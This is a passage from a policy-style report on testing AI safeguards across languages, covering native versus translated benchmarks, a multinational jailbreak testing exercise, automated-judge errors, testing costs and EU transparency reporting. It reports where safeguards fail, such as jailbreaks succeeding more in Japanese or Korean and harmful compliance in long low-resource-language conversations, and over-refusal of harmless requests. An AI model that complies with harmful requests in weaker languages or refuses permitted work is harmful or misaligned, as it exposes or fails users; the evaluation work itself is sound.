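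Tests written by native speakers can catch harms that translated tests miss, though the evidence for this is sometimes weaker than it looks. Mustafa and Wu cite a Chinese test built around Chinese values, on which ChatGPT gave unsafe responses 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese-language tests. Those two used simpler prompts, so the difference may have more to do with how hard the attacks were. Native authors can also be unrepresentative. One Arabic dataset has 12,000 prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

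Native-authored tests, like the country-specific attacks in *XL-SafetyBench*, have a drawback for a parity rule because a gap may only mean that one test was harder. Testers could avoid this problem by having English and Swahili speakers each write half the items, then translating each half into the other language. If the model does worse in Swahili on both halves, bad translation is an unlikely explanation. If it does worse only on the items translated from English, the translations are the first thing to check.

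### What existing datasets cover

Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They assessed each language separately, which gave them seven Hausa sets, ten Swahili sets and eight French sets. For each set, they recorded 31 details, such as who wrote the items and whether native speakers had reviewed them, and compared the published paper with the files people could download. One person assessed each set, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

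The table shows the best kind of material they found for each type of harm. "Native" means that people originally wrote the text in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, but partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
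| Misinformation | Translated or AI-generated | Native | Translated |

The lack of native material on self-harm in Hausa and Swahili is especially worrying because people often talk about suicide indirectly, and a translated English phrase may be nothing like what a Swahili speaker in distress would write. Coverage doesn't depend only on how much text a language has. Swahili, unlike French, has native material on misinformation because researchers built a dataset around an election.

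Only six of the 25 sets included a figure for how well human graders agreed in that language. On a similar scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two Hausa figures were 0.66 and 0.75, the French one was about 0.47, and the Swahili ones ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. The lowest figure came from a project that asked people to sort hateful posts by severity, using categories meant to work across countries. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories more than the graders. This is plausible because the project took unusual care to recruit local fact-checkers.

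Some datasets are also smaller than they appear. The *TukaBench* paper describes 986 Hausa items, but only 300 have been released. A Swahili dataset with 101,014 items combines three earlier collections, and other datasets in the audit reuse much of the same text. If a developer passed tests based on two of these overlapping datasets, part of the second test would repeat the first.

There is very little material for testing long conversations. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, who found that newer models had largely stopped complying with single harmful requests translated into low-resource languages but still gave harmful responses in 42% to 71% of longer conversations. For Hausa and Swahili, the audit found only one source of multi-turn dialogues, a dataset called UbuntuGuard.

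### UbuntuGuard and the quality of translations

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when a chatbot has broken a set of safety rules. It is based on questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote for an earlier Google-led project. The experts included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. They wrote in seven languages, but *UbuntuGuard* uses only questions in English.

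AI did most of the remaining work. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, and two other models wrote one conversation in which a chatbot follows the rules and another in which it breaks them. Google Translate then put everything into African languages. Because of the experts' knowledge, the test reflects local life better than a typical American benchmark does, but it was not written in Hausa or Yoruba by native speakers.

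To check the translations, the researchers had a language model score each test item out of 100. One native speaker each of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa then read 20 items, and the researchers concluded that translations scoring above 70 kept their meaning. They applied the same cut-off to the languages that no native speaker had checked.

The researchers kept all 435 Swahili test items, but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. They dropped Tumbuka altogether because its scores were close to zero. The remaining items are the ones translation software handled best, so they may also be easier for a model to understand.

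Onuoha and colleagues criticise Abdullahi and colleagues for keeping Hausa in UbuntuGuard even though the translated rules scored only 66.37 on average, below the cut-off. The criticism is partly unfair, because Abdullahi and colleagues removed the test items that scored too low, which reduced the Hausa test from 468 items to 278. But they also said they would drop any language with an average below 70, and they kept six such languages. The 1,656 Hausa training items were never scored automatically.

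Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models on the finished dataset. They graded the models by F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. DeepSeek-3.1 did best in the African languages, but its score fell from 98.4 in English to 80.6 when both the rules and the conversations were translated. PolyGuard, a filter built for 17 languages, scored slightly higher in the African languages (60.9) than in English (58.3), but did poorly in both.

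Bad translation may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. Swahili and Ewe translations both averaged above 93 on the automatic translation score. Yet when the rules stayed in English and only the conversations were translated, models made mistakes on 19% of the Swahili items and 41% of the Ewe ones. Either the models understand Ewe much less well, or the translation score is unreliable in Ewe, and an Ewe speaker would have to read the items to tell which. The English scores may also be slightly inflated, since Llama and Qwen models wrote the conversations and other models from those families took the test.

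### Using a reasoning model to guide translation

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) tried to make machine translation more dependable. They had a strong reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, write three sets of translation instructions, then tested each set with five other models on 70 items in Thai. Based on the results, they chose a cheap model and the instructions that put most weight on each item's purpose. That model then translated seven English test sets into 11 languages.

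Software checked the translations for missing parts, such as a lost message in a conversation. In two of the test sets, 978 translations failed this check. The researchers had another model retranslate them from the English originals, and ended up with 6,816 of the 6,820 translations they wanted.

This figure shows only that the translations are complete. A later check of all seven sets found that 1.2% of the translated items were still in English. The researchers also had a model label each prompt harmful or benign in every language. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign after translation. Many of these changes in label may be the model's mistakes, since it matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Its accuracy was up to 3.5 percentage points lower in the other languages, which the researchers take as a rough sign of how much translation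 had changed the items. They do not yet have verified checks by bilingual people.

The translations are good enough to reveal large gaps. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish, and a translation error of a few points could not explain a 28-point drop. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the opposite problem, refusing 6.4% of safe prompts in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the other languages. But if the rule allows a difference of only two points, a translation error of 3.5 points could decide whether a model passes.

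### Running the models: the joint exercise

The Singapore-led exercise is the best example of the whole procedure because government institutes had native speakers check the translations and grade the answers. By February 2025, the institutes had tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

The full English test had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams used people and machines to translate the prompts, and some languages got only part of the test. The Cantonese and Farsi versions, for example, had no jailbreak attempts, the category where safeguards were weakest, so their overall results are not comparable with those in Japanese.

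Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and each institute graded the answers in its own languages. On average across languages, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. Where the table gives two rates, each is for a different model.

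| Language | Safeguard results | Automated judge disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | No clear difference from English | 5% or less |
| English | Weaker than other languages on privacy | 5% or less |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 cases acceptable in English but not in Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English on average | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks worked 63.7% and 33% of the time (26.3% and 23% in English) | 18.9% |
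| Korean | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Malay | Generally weaker than in English | 5% or less |
| Mandarin Chinese | 65% and 67% of answers to jailbreaks acceptable | 10.6% |
| Swahili | Up to 31 points between the two models | 5% or less |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many answers hard to read | 15.0% |

The small French gap is misleading because larger differences mostly cancelled out. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks.

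The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. A safe answer in English is useless to someone who reads only Telugu, and a regulator can learn little from it about the model's safety in Telugu. The Telugu grader also marked many answers harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. The *TukaBench* graders would have counted these as "deflection" instead.

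Some prompts did not fit the places where they were graded. One asked for help copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* without permission. The Cantonese grader, who was judging for immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

The institutes had unequal influence over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya graded and analysed the Swahili answers, but others had chosen the list of harms, and there is no record of Kenya having direct access to the models. The Kenyan team could report problems with the answers, but probably could not follow them up with new prompts.

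### Grading the answers

When a model opened with a warning and then helped anyway, the automated judge often accepted the warning and missed the harmful part. In Farsi it often missed refusals that came in the middle of an answer. It also gave different verdicts on two versions of the same fictional story, one in English with a Western hero and one in Farsi with an Afghan hero.

On the Japanese team's 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, people found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge found only 41. For the second model, people found 30 and the judge 11. Relying on the judge alone would have lowered the first model's measured unsafe-response rate from 20.3% to 10.3%.

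The effect on a comparison between languages depends on how the judge's mistakes differ between them:

measured rate = c × t + f × (1 − t)

- t is the true unsafe-response rate.
- c is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches.
- f is the share of safe answers it wrongly marks as unsafe.

In these two hypothetical examples, the judge hides a real gap and then creates a false one:

| Example | True rate | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly marked | Measured rate |
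|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 90% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Japanese | 20% | 50% | 0% | 10.0% |
| English | 3% | 95% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Swahili | 3% | 95% | 3% | 5.8% |

In the first pair, the model looks slightly safer in Japanese than in English, but it is much less safe. In the second, a model that is equally safe in both languages would fail a two-point margin. False alarms on 3% of safe answers are enough to cause this failure because nearly all the answers are safe.

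The joint exercise nearly hid gaps this way. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them and found errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

A judge that works well on one test may not work well on another. In the Swahili part of this exercise, the judge disagreed with people no more than 5% of the time. But in a later exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Swahili, Telugu and Hindi had the most disagreement. The judges there were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. *TukaBench* had an even worse result in Hausa, where the judge agreed with human graders only 69.4% of the time.

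### Auditing the grades

Human graders make mistakes too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Most other languages in the joint exercise had very few graders, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, but the rest may have come from the graders.

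The graders could also see which model had written each answer and what the automated judge had decided, which may have influenced them. In the Japanese results, they agreed with all 52 of the judge's "unacceptable" verdicts. The judge may be right whenever it calls an answer unacceptable, or graders may find it hard to overrule a verdict they can see. Hiding the verdicts from graders would show which explanation is correct.

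A reviewer who suspects a problem should look at a random sample of the answers the judge passed, as well as the ones it flagged. Suppose the true unsafe-response rate is 3% and the judge catches only half of the unsafe answers. About 1.5% of the answers it passes will be unsafe, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them has roughly a 20% chance of finding no unsafe ones. Reading 300 reduces that chance to about 1%.

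If every model refuses a request in English and answers it in Malay, the Malay translation has probably changed the meaning. In one Malay item, "forge" was translated as a word that means "copy". A reviewer can find such items by listing the prompts with the largest gaps between languages and asking a native speaker to read those first. The native speaker should also read a random sample, because a mistranslation that makes the model look safe will not be on the list.

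Evaluators should check surprisingly good results just as carefully. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate speech detection competition in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, than in English (0.85 versus 0.81). The Bodo items were easier, and their labellers agreed with each other much more often.

### What would support a legal finding

A regulator that wants to fine a developer, or certify that its model shows language parity, needs results that would survive a challenge from the other side. At a minimum, the testers should be able to show that:

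1. Native speakers wrote some of the items, and others who had not worked on the translations checked the rest.
2. The report counts every item that the testers dropped or failed to translate.
3. Answers that are incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language have their own category.
4. At least two native speakers graded a random sample without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name, and the report shows how often they agreed.
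5. The report gives the judge's missed harms and false alarms separately for each language.
6. The regulator and the developer can both inspect the items, answers and grades in confidence.

None of these studies passes all six checks in any language, including English. Among other languages, French, Japanese, Korean and Mandarin probably come closest. Governments where these languages are spoken already have native-speaking graders and translated tests, so repeating the joint exercise with more graders and hidden verdicts would fix much of the problem. Arabic could follow if its test makers recruited more people outside Egypt.

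Swahili tests might be good enough for hate speech or misinformation if graders can agree on clearer categories, but not yet for self-harm. Hausa has usable native material only for hate speech and harassment. Telugu tests need more graders and better translations, and UbuntuGuard has too few reliable Nyanja items for almost any statistical test.

The evidence a regulator needs also depends on what it wants to show. A gap as large as Llama's 28 points in Turkish could support a finding against the developer even if the test had some flaws, once Turkish speakers had checked a sample of the items and grades. Showing that a Turkish gap is smaller than two points would take much better translations and grading than anyone has yet demonstrated. No test exists for self-harm in Hausa, so the regulator would first have to pay someone to write one.

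## The cost of testing and of closing gaps

Most of the cost of a multilingual test comes from human work, such as writing a Hausa test about self-harm, checking it and grading the answers. Running the model costs very little. A test that could show parity across 23 languages to within two percentage points would cost roughly $650,000 to $1.3 million the first time and much less to repeat. A large developer can easily afford that, but closing the gaps is harder. English safety training carries over poorly to some languages, and the usual remedies can make a model less helpful in those languages.

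### What a test in 23 languages costs

One formula covers the main costs:

cost = L × (P × t + G × g) + U

- L is the number of languages.
- P is the number of prompts in each language.
- t is the cost of translating and checking one prompt.
- G is the number of grades people give in each language.
- g is the cost of one grade.
- U is the cost of running the model.

A developer whose model has a true unsafe-response rate of 3% in every language needs about 1,350 to 2,700 prompts per language to have a good chance of passing in all 23 EU languages besides English. The number depends on how often the same requests produce unsafe responses in different languages.

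The Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union charges €91.50 to translate a page and another €63 to compare the translation with the original, according to its *Budget 2026* (2025). A page is about 1,500 characters, going by the limits in the Centre's *Translation of documents*. If ten requests fit on a page, each costs €15.45 to translate and check, or $17.77 at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. The Centre works for EU bodies, so a company might pay more or less elsewhere.

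Graders can be hired through Prolific, whose *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants in online studies at least $12 an hour and lists an added fee of about 43% for corporate customers. Speakers of a particular language can cost more. Prolific's *Thai*, an advert online in June 2026, offered fluent Thai speakers $20 to $26 an hour to evaluate AI. At $23 an hour plus the fee, a grade that takes three minutes costs $1.64. In the example below, two people grade every answer.

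Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, a 1,000-token answer to a 200-token request costs about four cents.

| Cost in 23 languages | 1,350 prompts each | 2,700 prompts each | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and checking | $552,000 | $1,103,000 | Once for each set of prompts |
| Grading by people | $102,000 | $204,000 | Every test |
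| Running the model | $1,300 | $2,600 | Every test |
| Total for the first test | $655,000 | $1,310,000 | |

These figures leave out the cost of writing the original requests, grading the English answers and paying staff to manage the work.

Repeating the smaller test costs only about $103,000, because the translations already exist. But a developer can't use the same prompts forever, since they may end up in training data. Replacing a fifth of them each year would cost another $110,000. A developer that updated its model five times a year and repeated the full test each time would spend about $627,000 a year, nearly as much as the first test cost.

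An automated judge helps more with repeat tests than with the first one. If people graded only 300 answers per language, the first test would be just 12% cheaper, but each repeat would cost about $24,000 instead of $103,000. This saving is worthwhile only in languages where the judge is reliable.

The cheapest option is to automate both translation and judging. The EU agency charges €0.30 a page for automatic translation, so the smaller test would cost less than $4,000 in total, which explains why so many researchers work this way. Having a linguist correct machine translation to the standard of an ordinary translation costs €86 a page, only 6% less than the ordinary translation itself. A lighter correction costs €51.50 a page, but it is meant to convey only the essential meaning, and one wrong word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

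The length of the test items affects the budget more than anything else. If each item were a one-page conversation, translation for the smaller test would cost $5.5 million. Developers can avoid most of this cost by translating a short description of the situation and having another model play the user, though native speakers would have to check that the simulated user sounds like a real person.

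### Tests of biological and cyber risk

An ordinary safeguard test needs graders who know the language, but a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs graders who also know the biology. The Frontier Model Forum lists the shortage of people with both skills as a major obstacle. There may be very few such graders for Latvian or Maltese.

If such an expert charges $200 an hour and spends two hours writing and checking each item and half an hour grading the answer, each item would cost $500, compared with about $21 for an ordinary prompt with two grades. A hundred items in each of 23 languages would cost $1.15 million, nearly as much as the larger safeguard test, which has 27 times as many prompts. Measuring uplift properly would cost even more, because each language would need its own group of participants and its own baseline.

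Some obstacles to translating test items are legal rather than financial. Two sets of US export controls, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations, may cover the technical content of some items. They can limit who may see an item and in which country, so a developer might need legal advice before sending one to a translator in Athens. Other countries have similar rules.

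The items themselves are also dangerous, and each extra language adds people who could leak them. With one translator, one checker and two graders for each language, 92 people would see at least some of the material. The Forum also warns about translation software and grading platforms that nobody has vetted for such content.

Translators already have ways of handling sensitive documents. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* describes an EU tender for confidential work in which only translators named in the contract could handle the texts, working on their own computers while connected to the agency's systems. The agency's surcharge for confidential documents is €20 a page. That is affordable, but paying it doesn't increase the number of Latvian speakers who understand virology.

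A leak can also spoil the test without helping any attacker. If a model has seen the English version of a question during training, it may recognise the Greek translation. The Forum notes that this is hard to detect, and recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing their items.

Developers can reduce the problem by using experts only where they need them. They could run dangerous capability tests in English and a few languages with important technical literature. In safeguard tests, any careful native speaker can recognise a clear refusal. If the model refused 97% of 1,350 requests in each language, a biologist would have to review only about 40 answers per language. The requests themselves would still need protection.

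### Who could pay

Developers profit from their products and can fix them, which is a reason to make them pay for their own tests. But if ten developers each translated 1,350 prompts into 23 languages, they would spend $5.5 million in total, or $550,000 each, on ten similar sets. Splitting the cost of one shared set would bring that down to about $55,000 each. A shared set would also make their results easier to compare and let a small developer use the same test as Google.

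A shared set could be public or private. Anyone can check a public set for bad translations, but developers can train on it, deliberately or not. A state institute could keep the set private and run the test for a fee. The Forum wants shared tests with controlled access, and it thinks AI safety institutes are well placed to find native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. The Forum represents companies that would save money under this arrangement, but its argument is still sound.

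The EU already pays for expert tests of AI. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes a €9.08 million budget in six parts, including weapons risks and cyberattacks. The parts average about €1.5 million each, though they may not be equal. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the weapons part and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) will develop the biological tests. Running these tests in even five EU languages could use much of such a budget.

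Foundations may pay for some of the data. The joint commitment in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets a five-year goal of enabling 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. The signatories agree to work on open language data, benchmarks, usable tools and responsible ways of reaching people.

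The commitment includes no spending figures and doesn't require signatories to test safeguards. "Reaching people safely" refers to privacy, consent and control over data. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's promises, but the partners are still working out how to govern the coalition. The Gates Foundation had pledged $1 billion for AI projects in health, education and farming a week earlier, but that money isn't specifically for languages.

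The project could still do a lot for accuracy, since more language data should reduce translation mistakes. Pollard gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model might translate as having "thrown away water". The plan emphasizes open data, which is excellent for training models but poor for testing their safety afterwards, because they may already have been trained on it. The coalition would benefit from keeping some of its material private.

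### Why English safety training transfers imperfectly

A test only shows that a gap exists. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) examined how well English safety training carries over to four African languages in three small models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) and in a version of Qwen adapted to African languages.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r(English), is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which they treat as the model's refusal signal. They calculated r(Hausa) in the same way and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

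share retained = [r(Hausa) · r(English)] / [r(English) · r(English)] × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A share of 100% means the full English signal is present, zero means none is, and a negative share means the difference points the other way. For Swahili in Llama, the calculation is 4.73 / 17.32, or 27.3%. These are the shares in a middle layer for directly translated requests:

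| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama keeps more than a tenth of the signal. Native speakers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made little difference to how much of the signal was kept, so awkward translation is probably not the main cause of the loss.

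The models may fail to connect a harmful request with refusal, or they may not understand the request. Mistral gave one fluent Swahili answer that helped with such a request, which supports the first explanation, but the models often produced garbled Amharic, which supports the second. The measurements are correlations, and all the models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and no specific safety training in these languages. Larger models may transfer more of their safety training across languages.

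Other research has found much better transfer. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found a common refusal direction across languages in which models had learned to be safe. Both findings can be true, since English training may carry over well to Korean or Thai, which a model already understands well, and hardly at all to Twi. If so, English training, the cheapest remedy, will work worst for the languages that need it most.

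### What safety training costs the user

Safety training can also make answers to harmless requests worse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether this effect is equal across languages. They compared four open-weight models with versions of those models that had lost their refusal behaviour. Both versions answered 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful.

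The "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons the version without safeguards wins. At 50%, the judge has no overall preference. One check pooled three models, and separate figures are available for Qwen3-32B:

| Language | Safety Cost, three models pooled | Safety Cost, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 35.8% | 55.6% |
| Thai | 41.2% | 45.0% |
| Korean | 44.3% | Not reported |
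| Vietnamese | Not reported | 47.0% |
| Arabic | Not reported | 44.1% |

In the pooled results, every figure is below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the model with its safeguards intact, even in Korean, perhaps because removing them also damages the model in other ways. This makes "cost" a slightly misleading name. The differences between languages are more informative. Korean users benefited less from the safeguarded model than English users did, and GPT-5.2 ranked the languages in the same order when it repeated the judging.

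Yoon and colleagues say that safeguards consistently degrade harmless answers more in other languages than in English, but Qwen3 is an exception, with the largest effect in English. They attribute this to Qwen3's weaker safeguards in other languages. A filter that rarely reacts to Arabic won't spoil many harmless Arabic answers, but it won't stop many harmful ones either.

They tested this explanation by training two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One copy then received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in the other four languages tested. English safety training evidently affected English answers most, which fits the poor transfer in the African study.

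Safety training for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 reduced unsafe answers by similar amounts in each language, but it lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests more outside English. On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of this difference. The models still answered after the training, but with fewer practical steps and less detail. A parity rule that covered both unsafe responses and over-refusal would miss this, because a less detailed answer counts as neither.

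The human check was small, with one native speaker each for English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the speaker nor the judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Outsiders can't repeat the study on closed models such as Claude, but the developers of those models could if they keep versions from before safety training.

### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy is to add safety examples in more languages. The even protection in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 suggests that this can work for well-supported languages. Having people translate 20,000 half-page examples would cost about $1.05 million per language, or $24 million for 23 languages. Machine translation would cost about $3,500 per language, so most developers will choose it despite its errors.

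Training a model on more text in a language isn't enough to close a safety gap without safety examples. The Qwen model adapted to African languages understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well, but it often complied with harmful requests, even in English. Teaching a model a new language may weaken its existing safeguards, although this one example can't prove that.

A second approach, cross-language alignment, trains the model to treat the same request alike in every language. Self-distillation, for example, uses the model's own answers in a strong language to train it in weaker ones, so nobody has to write new answers. Soteria, a 2025 method, instead adjusts parts of the model that matter for a particular language. Yoon and colleagues cite it among attempts to balance safety and helpfulness.

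These methods cost less than collecting new data, but they can only carry the model's behavior in its best language over to other languages. If the model is too cautious in English, it may become too cautious in the others as well. For Qwen3, copying English could raise the Safety Cost in Arabic from 44% towards 57%. The methods also have less to work with in Hausa, where almost none of the English signal is present.

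The third remedy is a separate multilingual filter, which a developer can add or update without retraining the model. PolyGuard, from 2025, is one example, but it scored poorly on the UbuntuGuard benchmark in both English and African languages, which shows that equal performance across languages doesn't by itself make a filter effective.

Filters can also block many harmless requests to stop a few unsafe answers. Suppose users send 100,000 requests in Hausa, of which 100 are harmful, and the model answers eight of those unsafely. A filter that stops six of the eight unsafe answers but also blocks 5% of the harmless requests will turn away 4,995 of them.

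When its biology and cybersecurity filters flag a request, Anthropic often sends it to a less capable model instead of blocking it, so the user still gets an answer. But if the filters wrongly flagged biology students more often when they wrote in Korean than in English, students writing in Korean would get the weaker model more often, and the over-refusal rate wouldn't show this. A developer that uses this method should count these transfers by language.

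No remedy clearly closes the gap in low-resource languages without side effects. A developer should therefore measure unsafe responses, over-refusal and the quality of harmless answers before and after each fix, in both the target language and English.

### The burden on different developers

For a large laboratory, $655,000 is little compared with what it costs to train a leading model. The laboratory can also hire linguists, keep private test sets and retrain a model that does poorly on a test. Time is a bigger problem, since 23 rounds of human grading could delay a release by weeks if the laboratory hasn't recruited graders in advance.

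A small developer pays the same amount for testing but has far fewer customers. The first test costs less than a cent per user for a company with 100 million users, but $13 per user for one with 50,000. A company with a budget of $5 million would spend 13% of it on one test. Testing only the five languages its customers use would cut the cost to about $142,000 at the same number of prompts, and a shared test set would cut it much further.

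Small developers that build on a large developer's model can do little more than add a filter or change the product's instructions. It makes sense for the large developer to test the model and for the small ones to test only what they have changed, so that hundreds of companies don't each pay to find the same weakness in Greek, for example.

An open-weight release costs less to test in one respect, because the developer can't keep updating copies people have already downloaded, but the developer can't repair or withdraw those copies either. Users can remove any filter that comes with the model, so the developer has to rely mainly on training, which is the most expensive remedy to do well. Even that protection is fragile, as the stripped-down versions in the Safety Cost study show.

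Openness also lets other people do some of the work. A university in Kano could test an open model in Hausa and train a better version without asking permission, which it couldn't do with Claude or GPT. If a rule made the original developer pay to cover 23 languages before release, a small team might keep its model closed or not release it, and the university couldn't improve it.

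## Reporting results by language

A developer that has paid for tests in 23 languages can still keep the results to itself. A rule requiring disclosure by language would make it publish them or send them to a regulator, however bad they are. Large online platforms in the EU have had a similar duty since 2023, but many of the figures they publish are hard to use.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

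The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, to publish reports on their content moderation twice a year. Content moderation means removing or restricting posts that break the law or the platform's own rules. Article 15 requires these platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and Article 42 requires accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. They must also report their moderation staff, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States" (quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023). The act sets no minimum for staff or accuracy.

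The table compares German with a much smaller language on two platforms. The figures come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, and from a report by X.

| Figure | German | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's moderators (Facebook and Instagram) | 635 | 1 (Maltese) |
| Automated removals that Facebook later reversed | 18.5% | 24.7% (Maltese) |
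| X's moderators | 69 | 1 (Bulgarian) |
| X's error figures | By country only | By country only |

Meta had no reviewers for Irish, although about 4,600 other people worldwide review content such as nudity, where language rarely matters. X had one moderator whose main language was Italian and one whose main language was Bulgarian. English was the main language of 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators, who also handle posts from outside the EU.

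It is hard to tell from these figures whether Maltese users get worse moderation, because Meta doesn't report how many Maltese posts it removed. If it reversed 21 removals out of 85, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%, so Maltese might be no worse than German. If it reversed 2,100 out of 8,500, the difference would almost certainly be real.

A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator of accuracy, since some restored posts had not been removed in error and some errors are never corrected. Irish had one of the lowest rates, 6.3%, but this may be because Facebook's software is very good at Irish, or because Irish speakers rarely appeal or rarely win. The rate also excludes harmful posts that the software missed.

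### Eight platforms and one template

Platforms at first used many different formats for their transparency reports. Common templates took effect in July 2025, and the first reports to use them came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large social media platforms and found problems in all of them.

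Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages. X gave them for seven languages and Pinterest for none, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. (Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures as by language in one place and by country in another.) Country figures are least useful for linguistic minorities. An average for Finland, for example, would not show the accuracy for its Swedish speakers.

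A system with high accuracy can also perform very poorly. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content, but its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches, was only 0.15%. If YouTube calculated these figures in the usual way, about 1,080 of every 100,000 posts broke the rules and the software caught two of them. Accuracy was still high because nearly all posts were harmless and the software left them up. Trujillo and colleagues question whether the 0.15% means the same thing as the recall of over 99.9% that YouTube reported for ads. Even so, an AI report should never combine harmful and harmless requests into one accuracy score, because a model could then score well while failing nearly every harmful request.

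The reports also lack a measure of workload. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the DSA does not oblige platforms to report the language of the content they moderate, so readers can't tell whether 69 German speakers are many or few. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* addresses this by comparing staff numbers with the volume of posts. The Media Leader reported that on X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. YouTube, by contrast, gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than it gave English. Researchers could not have found this without the staffing figures that the law requires.

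### Staffing and accuracy after publication

There is little evidence that publishing these figures made platforms do better. X's first report, in 2023, listed 81 moderators for German, 52 for French and two for Italian, according to the Daily Dot. The later report listed 69 for German, 67 for French and one for Italian. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), citing the first report, puts X's English-speaking staff at more than 2,000. That number later fell to 1,117.

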